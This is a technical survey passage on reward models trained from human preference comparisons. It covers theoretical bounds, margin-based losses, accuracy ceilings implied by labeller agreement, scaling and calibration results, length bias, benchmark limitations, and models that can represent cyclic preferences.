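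In the reversal with ε = 0.4, the ranking gap is zero because the order A, B, C ranks every pair correctly. The logistic gap is 0.042 because scores can match any one of the three preference probabilities but not all of them at once. The best fit has no excess logistic loss, but the bound only limits its excess ranking error to Γ(0.042), which is large enough to allow the 6.6 points.

One such limit holds for every reward function and every distribution. If a model misranks a pair with preference probability p, its KL divergence on that pair is at least (2p − 1)²/2, while the extra ranking error is 2p − 1. Averaging over pairs gives

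err(r) − irreducible error ≤ √(2 × average KL divergence).

This bound is loose for the reversal, where it allows up to 29 points of excess ranking error, but it becomes informative when the Bradley-Terry model fits well. For the Chatbot Arena votes, the misfit remaining after Xing's rough correction for noise was 0.0013 bits, which limits the excess ranking error to at most about 4 points.

### A negative result for neural networks

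In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that no useful H-consistency bound holds for some classes of reward functions. They assume that the class contains the function that scores every response zero and, for any pair of responses, a function that ranks the pair correctly. They also assume that for any ε > 0, there is a pair of different responses whose scores differ by at most ε under every function in the class. They call this last property equicontinuity, though it is weaker than the usual meaning of the term, and argue that neural networks have it because near-synonyms get nearly equal scores. Under these assumptions, any Γ that is continuous at zero and works for every distribution must be at least 1 everywhere. The bound then only limits the excess ranking error to 100 percentage points, which is true of any reward function.

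The proof needs only one pair of responses, A and B. Suppose all labellers prefer B, and no function in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. The best function puts B ahead by 0.01 and has a logistic loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for the zero function. In Mohri and Zhong's convention, a tie counts as a prediction for the first response, A, so the zero function is always wrong, while the best function is always right. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair. As the largest possible separation shrinks, the difference in logistic loss approaches zero, but the difference in ranking error remains 100 percentage points. The result doesn't depend on how one counts ties, because the class also contains a function that puts A slightly ahead.

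The theorem in *Mind the Gap* is about the excess loss, but the abstract describes the result more strongly, as a case where minimising the loss "to zero" leaves a high ranking error. The loss itself can't approach zero while the ranking error stays high, because any misranked or tied comparison has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 (about 0.693), so the ranking error is at most the logistic loss divided by ln 2. In the one-pair example, every function in the class has a loss close to 0.693, the same as guessing, so a developer who checked the average loss would see that the model had learned almost nothing.

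The theorem is also a worst-case result over distributions, and its example consists entirely of a pair that the class can barely separate. If such pairs make up 2% of a developer's comparisons, misranking all of them adds at most 2 percentage points to the error. But these pairs may be important even if they are rare. For example, two long answers that differ only in one digit, which is wrong in one of them, may get nearly equal scores, although every careful labeller would prefer the correct answer.

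The theorem also applies only to networks whose weights are bounded in some way. If the developer can multiply the final layer by any number, a function that ranks a pair correctly can be scaled up to separate the two scores as widely as one likes, so no pair meets the equicontinuity condition. Mohri and Zhong use scaling to prove that driving the logistic loss to zero also eliminates the ranking error if the data contain finitely many pairs, labellers never disagree, and some function in a class closed under scaling ranks every pair correctly. Human comparisons usually don't meet the condition that labellers never disagree.

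### Requiring a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose requiring the scores of any two responses to differ by at least a margin γ. Misranking a pair with preference probability p then produces an excess logistic loss of at least γ(2p − 1) on that pair. If both gaps are zero and the class also contains functions that separate each pair by exactly γ in either direction, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by γ.

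Continuous networks can rarely satisfy such a rule. If a model prefers a short answer for one prompt and a long one for another, and the prompt could change gradually from one to the other, the score difference would have to pass through zero on the way. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss instead. The loss on a comparison becomes

ln(1 + e^(γ − d)),

where d is the chosen response's lead. The loss is now large unless the chosen response leads by clearly more than γ. Since a misranked comparison costs at least ln(1 + e^γ), they can bound the ranking error again, but the bound includes an extra term for how far the class falls short of the margin.

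That extra term can be so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing. For the pair whose scores can differ by at most 0.01, a margin of 1 gives an extra term of 0.994, so the bound allows an excess ranking error of more than 99 percentage points. Changing the loss doesn't widen the score differences a class can produce. Disagreement between labellers also makes the extra term large. If every pair splits 70 to 30, the term is 0.54 with a margin of 1, even for a class that can produce any scores. It would be 0.58 without a margin, and it only falls towards 0.30 as the margin becomes very large.

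A fixed margin also requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. In *structure-aware DPO*, Mohri and Zhong make the margin proportional to how much the responses differ in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. They compared how often the trained language model's implied rewards ranked pairs correctly under this method, ordinary DPO, and SimPO, a DPO variant that uses the same margin for every pair.

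| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | Structure-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are small except on the most ambiguous pairs, but they appear on two datasets with two language models. Mohri and Zhong set the average margin to match SimPO's, so margin size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement over SimPO. In a separate test on 200 prompts, another model rated structure-aware DPO's responses above ordinary DPO's 58.5% of the time. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system rather than people.

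Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, ordinary DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17, while the structure-aware version reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to relaxed margins on similar responses. But ordinary DPO has no margin to relax, and adding one can only raise the loss for the same scores. The lower loss therefore means the structure-aware model separated the synonyms more widely, which matches the reported score differences of 6.3 for that model and 1.7 for ordinary DPO.

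The other experiment used human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a margin of 1. Accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic loss. Human labellers disagree too often for any model to predict 99.7% of their choices on new pairs, so that figure probably measures how well the model fitted its training pairs.

Margins also don't reliably correct the reversal in the example where the learner can separate every pair as widely as it likes. With ε = 0.4 and a margin of 1, the best fit still puts B ahead of A by about 0.12, the same lead as without a margin. With a margin of 4, A comes first, but by only 0.03.

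## How closely trained reward models predict human choices

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct prediction, which makes accuracy equal to 100% minus the ranking error. Published accuracies on people's choices between ordinary responses are mostly between 60% and 80%. How good these accuracies are depends on how much of the remaining 20 to 40 points of error any reward model could remove.

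### Accuracy on human comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, a reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

InstructGPT used reward models with 6 billion parameters and rankings for about 33,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a test of whether such models learn only the tastes of particular labellers. The labellers were divided into five groups, and models were trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The drop is small, but all of these labellers had passed the same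 screening test, so it might be larger for people outside the project. *The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, puts the usual maximum accuracy on held-out data at 60% to 75%.

Newer tests use votes from the public. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where nobody trains the voters or checks their choices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared many reward models on these votes. Eight earlier open models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored between 59.2% and 64.2%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, scored 67.7%.

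The eight models that Liu and colleagues trained themselves scored between 65.3% and 79.8%, although none has more than 8 billion parameters. The base model made a surprising difference. Of two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 26 million pairs, the one built on Qwen3 scored 70.6% and the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 77.3%. The 79.8% score came from an experimental Llama version that also learned from discarded pairs after the researchers reversed their labels.

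Newly collected votes would be a stronger test of these highest figures, because Liu and colleagues gathered their training pairs from more than 40 public sources, which can overlap with public tests. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of an earlier Skywork dataset removed 4,957 pairs because they overlapped with prompts in a popular benchmark.

*DualEval* (2026) reports a smaller test on 891 pairs for which human voters had a clear preference. Overall, a proprietary reward model predicted 75% of the winners and a public one 62%. The proprietary model did best on mathematics, where voters can often check the answer, with 87.5%, and reached 73.9% on coding. These groups contain only 120 and 195 pairs respectively, so sampling error alone could move either figure by about 6 points.

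### What labeller agreement implies about the ceiling

The irreducible error sets a ceiling on accuracy, which a model reaches by always predicting the majority's choice. Developers often compare a reward model with the rate at which two labellers agree. That rate is the accuracy of using one random labeller's choice to predict another's, and it can be lower than the ceiling but not higher.

For a pair with preference probability p, let d = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when labellers are unanimous. Two independently drawn labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. The best predictor is right with probability (1 + d)/2. Averaging over the comparison distribution gives the agreement rate A and the ceiling C:

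A = (1 + E[d²])/2 and C = (1 + E[d])/2.

Since d lies between 0 and 1, E[d] is at least E[d²] and at most its square root. Therefore

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

If two labellers agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting a labeller's choices is between 73% and 84%. This ceiling is 73% if labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. A reward model with 73% accuracy could therefore be at the ceiling or up to 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

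InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy in predicting their choices lies between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% nearly matches the agreement rate but may be far below the ceiling. For the news summaries, the model scored 66.5%, and the ceiling lies between 66.9% and 79.1%.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. At that rate, a reward model could predict these human choices with at most 75.5% accuracy.

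If a reward model really predicts 79.8% of Arena votes, the ceiling must be at least that high, and the same inequality then implies that two Arena voters would agree on at least 68% of pairs.

Labellers are less likely to agree by chance when they choose among more than two responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four, and two labellers agreed on 46% of the summarisation tasks, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The same reasoning with four options puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 46% and 65%.

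### Using several labels per pair

Developers can narrow the range by collecting more than three labels for each pair. Three labels don't narrow it, because the chance that all three match depends only on the average of d², which the agreement rate already gives. In both extreme cases with 73% agreement, for example, three labellers are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs.

A fourth label per pair distinguishes the two cases. Four labels divide two against two on 20% of pairs if labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, but on only 11% if every pair splits them 84 to 16. A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect this difference.

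The summarisation project offers another clue. Taking the majority of three labels instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers' own judgements from 72% to 77%. If pairs were either unanimous or evenly split, a majority of three would predict a further label no better than one label does. If every pair were equally contested, agreement would rise to 78%. In general, the agreement between a majority of three and a further label is

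1/2 + (3E[d²] − E[d⁴])/4.

The 72% implies that E[d²] is 0.44, and the 77% then implies that E[d⁴] is about 0.24. By Hölder's inequality, E[d] must be at least √(0.44³/0.24), or about 0.60. The ceiling for these summaries is therefore roughly 80% to 83%, well above the agreement rate.

This estimate treats the researchers' judgements as if they came from more labellers in the same pool, which is doubtful. It is also sensitive to rounding, since a one-point change in the 77% moves the lower end by 2 or 3 points. Still, it suggests that a reward model that only matched the rate at which labellers agree with each other on these summaries could improve by several points.

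### Separating approximation error from excess risk

Once a developer has an estimate of the irreducible error, the rest of the ranking error consists of approximation error and excess risk. More comparisons reduce the excess risk but leave the approximation error unchanged, so a learning curve can help to separate them. The developer trains the same network on samples of increasing size and fits a curve such as

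err(n) = c + b/n^α,

where n is the number of comparisons and c is the error that the curve approaches.

Suppose the error is 32% with 10,000 comparisons, 30% with 40,000 and 29% with 160,000. Each fourfold increase brings half the improvement of the previous one, so if the trend continues, the error approaches 28%. If repeated labels put the irreducible error at 20%, the approximation error is about 8 points and the excess risk at 160,000 comparisons is about 1 point. This calculation assumes that training finds the best function in the class. As the previous section showed, the function with the lowest logistic loss may rank less accurately than the best one, and the 8 points would then include that difference.

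*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that doubling the data raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1 points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Over the range tested, more data added about 3 points in total and larger models added about 11. Doubling the data again would probably have helped, so the models still had some excess risk with 64,000 comparisons.

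The gains from size are harder to interpret. A larger network can lower the approximation error, but it also starts with better representations of text and may learn more from the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues' four Qwen3 models, all trained on the same 26 million pairs, also improved with size. Their accuracy on Arena votes rose from 65.3% with 0.6 billion parameters to 67.6%, 69.5% and then 70.6% with 8 billion, or about 1.4 points per doubling. The total gain shows that at least 5 points of the smallest model's error were reducible.

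Reward models can also improve without new annotation. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a model trained on feedback from ordinary conversations with language models does about as well on several benchmarks as models trained on annotated pairs.

### Learning curves when the training data come from elsewhere

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran one of the largest scaling experiments. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The answer with more net votes counted as chosen. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the logistic loss fell steadily as the training data grew. On tests with verifiable answers, only the largest model improved consistently. On subjective choices, including Arena votes, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

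Accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs kept improving with more data and larger models, so the models were still learning what Stack Exchange users like. The flat curve on Arena comparisons is therefore not evidence of a ceiling, since Arena voters may like different things. A learning curve can't separate approximation error from excess risk when the test comparisons come from a different distribution than the training data.

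The source of the training data had a large effect on accuracy, even with the same model size and number of pairs. Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 800,000 pairs from one website, predicted 62.8% of Arena votes when the pairs came from Stack Exchange, 60.2% when they came from Quora and 55.1% when they came from Reddit. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted 62.9%.

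Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained models directly on three preference datasets. These are their accuracies on Arena votes after an adjustment for length and formatting:

| Training data | Pairs | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| RLHFlow mixture | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% |

Using a model about ten times larger adds only 1.4 to 2 points. Switching from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback, which has more pairs, adds almost nothing, perhaps because trained people labelled HelpSteer2 and an AI system labelled UltraFeedback. Training on Stack Exchange first adds 0.6 to 1.9 points. The best result in the experiment, 68.9%, comes from the largest model with both stages of training.

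Liu and colleagues found that the quality of labels matters more than their number. Adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not raise the starting model's average benchmark score, while adding pairs that people or language models had checked raised it steadily. In a preliminary run, a model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a curated set of 16 million, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

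The gain also depended on how annotators checked the pairs. Adding pairs they had judged by reading the conversation and both responses raised the average score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and its criteria, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, code execution and other AI models. But most of these benchmarks reward correct answers, so labels from people who check facts fit them better. The averages don't show that such labels also predict the choices of people who don't check.

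Some researchers avoid the problem of an unknown ceiling by replacing the human labellers with another reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trains models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. The experimenters know the scores behind every label, so they can measure each model's shortfall directly. However, this setup guarantees that a reward function can represent the target preferences, which may not be true of human preferences. Each prompt contributes 300 comparisons, so the largest dataset covers only 1,000 prompts.

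### Calibration

A reward model's scores imply a probability that people will choose one response over another. If the model is calibrated, then among all comparisons where it gives one response a 70% chance, people choose that response 70% of the time. Developers can check this with one label per pair by grouping held-out comparisons by predicted probability and counting the choices in each group.

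A model that ranks well can be overconfident. Suppose it ranks 73% of comparisons correctly but always gives the response it ranks higher a 95% chance of being chosen. Its average logistic loss is 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response a 50% chance. Multiplying every score by 0.34 would lower the 95% to 73% and the loss to 0.58 without changing the ranking.

A model can be calibrated without being useful. If the order of the two responses is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. A model that is calibrated within broad groups can still give wrong probabilities for individual pairs, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Measuring these errors requires several labels per pair.

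Published tests of reward models mostly measure accuracy, but some experiments give indirect evidence about calibration. In *WorldPM*, the loss on subjective choices rose, possibly because the models became overconfident. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this by rescaling the score differences to fit the test choices as well as possible, while also adjusting for style. The models still didn't improve with more training data, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

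Wang, He and colleagues tested a reward model that produces many possible scores for a response instead of one. They compared these scores with repeated human labels and found that the scores formed more distinct clusters as people disagreed more. The distribution of scores therefore contains some information about which responses people dispute. A full calibration test would also need to check whether the predicted probabilities match the shares of people who choose each response.

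As a different check, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes some prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several equally good answers. A reward model scores well if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This test detects arbitrary preferences between "red" and "green", but it doesn't compare predicted probabilities with human choices.

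### Length and formatting

Part of a reward model's accuracy comes from surface features of the text, such as length. Early in *WorldPM*'s training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose slowly. The model quickly learned to favour longer answers and spent most of its training learning when people preferred shorter ones.

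If labellers choose longer responses more often, a model with low ranking error should take length into account, but a model can rely on it too much. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly length and formatting marks, such as those for lists and bold text, correlated with people's choices and with the model's predictions. Both correlations were positive, but the correlation with the model's predictions was consistently higher. This correlation declined as the model and the training data grew.

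The reward model for summaries also relied too much on length. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, separates content from style by presenting the same correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for several published models and for a 9-billion-parameter model trained for the paper in the ordinary way.

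| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 9-billion-parameter model | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

If style had no effect, each model would have the same score in all three columns. The ordinary model scored 45 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, so changing only the style reversed its ranking in at least 45% of cases. On the hard comparisons, it did worse than guessing. The newer Llama-based model scored only about 10 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones.

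These results don't show how much of the accuracy on human choices comes from style, because RM-Bench controls for style, unlike ordinary comparisons. To estimate this, a developer can fit a simple model that predicts choices from length and formatting alone, then measure how much the reward model adds. Wang, Lin and colleagues similarly combine a model's score with the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, using the weights that best predict the labels. With this adjustment, the largest model predicts Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter model, an advantage that is hard to see otherwise. The adjustment makes little difference on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines.

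### Why benchmark scores don't estimate agnostic risk

Agnostic risk is an average over the comparisons that labellers face, including those on which they disagree. Benchmarks for reward models mostly leave out such disagreements. *RewardBench* (2024) describes its test cases as structured and out of distribution, meaning that they deliberately differ from the training comparisons. It uses pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other.

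RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and Malik and colleagues used a different method to establish the right answer in almost every area. In the factuality tests, a response counts as accurate or inaccurate only if two language models independently agree. Programs check whether responses follow precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", and the researchers inspected every mathematics problem by hand. For safety, they avoided some questions where users might disagree about what a model should do.

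Removing disputed pairs raises the best possible score even if the labellers and their preferences stay the same. If labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible score is 73%. If a developer then keeps only the pairs on which four labellers agree, 87% of the remaining pairs come from the unanimous group, and the best possible score rises to about 94%. A reward model's score could therefore rise by 21 points without any change to the model.

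Using verified answers also makes the benchmark score measure correctness rather than agreement with labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers choose a confident answer with a hidden mistake over a correct one. A reward model that picks the correct answer is scored as right on the benchmark but matches only 40% of the labellers' choices. Many developers would prefer this model to one that picks the flawed answer, even though its ranking error on the labellers' choices is higher.

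RewardBench 2 also weights prompts differently. It averages the scores for its six areas equally, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest 495, so a prompt in the smallest area counts almost five times as much as one in the largest. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two responses. If the three comparisons were independent, a score of 84.6% on the factuality prompts would mean ranking the correct response above each wrong one about 95% of the time.

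Liu and colleagues' results from July 2025 show how far benchmark scores can lie from accuracy on human choices:

| Reward model | Arena votes (PPE) | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 90.4% | 66.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 64.2% | 95.1% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 93.7% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 96.4% | 84.1% |
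| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 79.8% | 97.8% | 86.5% |

INF-ORM ranks 95.1% of RewardBench's pairs correctly but predicts only 64.2% of Arena votes. The Qwen3 model scores lower on RewardBench but predicts 6 percentage points more of the votes. Across 31 open models, Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

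The last row of the table has the highest scores in that comparison, and the Skywork models were still strong a year later. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026), a Skywork model had the highest average over three reward benchmarks, at 90.3%. The paper's own method, which judges responses by a learned list of criteria, averaged 87.2% but did much better on precise instructions, scoring 81.9% to Skywork's 64.1%. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 84.1% on RewardBench 2, the highest of the three scalar reward models it includes. A system that applies written criteria with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 82.3%.

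Newer benchmarks cover narrower fields or more varied preferences. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) measures pairwise accuracy on legal questions. It presents each pair in both orders to models that judge by writing text, because the order can affect their verdict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests for relying on general standards such as correctness and helpfulness when people's preferences depend on their circumstances. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises curated preference data on similar grounds.

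In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases whose prompts express different preferences, with several wordings of each prompt. The best model picked the right response in 49.27% of cases. Both RMGAP and RewardBench use designed cases rather than samples from ordinary use, so this low figure is no better an estimate of agnostic risk than the high ones on RewardBench. Estimating agnostic risk requires a random sample of the comparisons that labellers would normally see, including disputed ones.

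## Whether models without a single score fit human choices better

A reward model gives a response the same score whichever response it is compared with. This restriction may cause part of the model's approximation error, and other limits of the network cause the rest. A developer can estimate how much the restriction contributes by training a model without it on the same comparisons and comparing how well the two models predict held-out human choices.

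If the larger class contains the single-score class, its best-in-class error can't be higher. The difference between the two best-in-class errors is the cost of using a single score, and the developer observes

gain in accuracy = cost of the single score − extra excess risk of the larger model.

If the larger model fits no better, the restriction to a single score probably reduces accuracy little on those comparisons, but the larger model may also need more data. Learning curves for both models help distinguish these explanations.

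A model that reads both responses together may also outperform a single-score model for reasons unrelated to cycles, for example because it detects small differences between long answers. This can happen even when each test prompt has only two responses, which rules out cycles. Measuring how much accuracy a single-score model loses because of cycles requires labellers to compare at least three responses to the same prompt.

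Some improvements also leave accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, labellers choose A over B, B over C and A over C 70% of the time each. A larger class can match all three probabilities and lower the logistic loss, but accuracy stays at 70%. For the Chatbot Arena votes on whole language models, the misfit that Xing estimated allows a gain of at most about 4 points.

### Reading both responses together

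A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response people will choose. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) build one by asking a language model which of two summaries is better and training its answer on comparisons. Such a model can represent any preference probabilities, including cyclic ones. Munos and colleagues note that, with unlimited data and a rich enough model class, its best prediction for each pair is the true preference probability, regardless of how often labellers see that pair. The best single scores, however, can change with how often each pair is compared.

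*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of models that compare responses in pairs. Swapping the two responses can change the prediction, even if the developer shuffled their order during training. Averaging the log-odds from both orders fixes this but doubles the number of predictions. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, or 9,900 in both orders, while a reward model needs only 100 scores.

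### A cycle in two coordinates

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this work by giving each response a short list of numbers, called a preference embedding. In the simplest version, one response has coordinates (a, b) and the other (a', b'), and the log-odds that people choose the first are

s = ab' − ba'.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two predicted probabilities add to 1. If b is 1 for every response, s becomes a − a', and the model is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score.

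To encode a cycle, place three responses at equal angles around a circle:

A = (0.99, 0), B = (−0.495, 0.857), C = (−0.495, −0.857).

For A and B, s is 0.99 × 0.857 − 0 × (−0.495), or 0.85. It is also 0.85 for B and C and for C and A, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. In general, s is the product of the two responses' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. Each response therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it.

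Two coordinates can reproduce any log-odds among three responses. Longer lists may need more, and Zhang and colleagues prove that enough coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds. Their trained models use two to eight. The network computes each response's coordinates once, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

### Random scores and mixtures

Another approach keeps a score for each response but makes it random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if labellers add independent errors to each response's true value, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with the same spread for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case of a probabilistic reward model.

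Siththaranjan and colleagues let the spread differ between responses. Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(y chosen over y') = Φ( (μ − μ') / √(σ² + σ'²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, this model can put A's chance against C anywhere between 70% and 100%, though not at either limit. It can't represent a cycle of majorities, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

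Their categorical model assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels, which allows weak cycles. Suppose response A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, B to score 1, 6 or 8, and C to score 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. In a cycle of three responses with independent random scores, these probabilities can't all exceed about 62%.

A mixture model instead assumes several types of labeller, each with its own reward function. If type k makes up a share wₖ of the pool, then

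P(y chosen over y') = Σ wₖ σ( rₖ(x, y) − rₖ(x, y') ).

Three equally common types with the orders from Condorcet's paradox can produce a cycle with majorities of almost 67%. The categorical model can't reach this figure because it draws the two scores independently, as if different people had judged the two responses. No mixture can produce a cycle in which every majority is above 67%, because mixtures must satisfy the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested.

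| Model | Strongest cycle of three responses (chance of each majority choice) |
|---|---|
| Single score, or mean and variance | No cycle |
| Categorical distribution over scores | About 62% |
| Mixture of reward functions | Up to 67% |
| Preference embedding or pairwise model | Any level below 100% |

A per-annotator model takes the labeller's identity as an input. If each labeller's preferences are fixed, it can predict every choice correctly even when labellers disagree, so the ceilings calculated from labeller agreement don't apply to it. But to predict a new labeller's choices, the developer needs some of that person's choices or other information about them.

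### Comparisons on human labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to compare an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score, with two models that predict a distribution of scores. Some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the models' inputs didn't indicate which criterion applied. On held-out human judgements of helpfulness, accuracy was 68.2% for the ordinary model, 68.4% for the mean-and-variance model and 66.2% for the categorical model. Predicting a distribution therefore improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

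An ordinary reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons reached 72.6%, despite having less data. Separating the two criteria added more than 4 points. In this case, most of the avoidable error came from mixing the criteria rather than from giving each response one score. The test couldn't have shown error caused by cyclic preferences, since each conversation had only two responses to compare.

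The distributions did help detect the mixed criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses' mean scores, rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data.

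They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, and the categorical model did so for 32.1%. When they ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of the mean, the categorical model's figure fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The distributions helped avoid disputed responses but didn't improve the prediction of choices.

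Language models that read both responses and write a judgement before choosing one are also pairwise models. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted Arena votes better than eight earlier reward models but worse than the researchers' own best single-score model. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the single score. But unless overlap with the training data inflated the best model's accuracy, the single-score restriction can't explain the earlier reward models' lower accuracy.

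On benchmarks, the criteria-based methods in *Skill-RM* and *Support Vector Rubrics* also scored slightly lower overall than a Skywork reward model.

### Comparisons on benchmarks and constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and preference embeddings on the same 80,000 or so pairs and tested them on RewardBench.

| Base model | Single score | Embeddings with 2 to 8 coordinates |
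|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 80.3% to 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.4% to 91.9% |

The smaller model's large gain probably doesn't come from representing cycles, because RewardBench's verifiable answers leave little room for cyclic preferences. The gain shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger base model, which suggests that extra coordinates mainly help a weak network to learn. The Llama result also depends on design details. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of embedding size, normalisation and prompt-dependent scaling, and three scored below the ordinary reward model.

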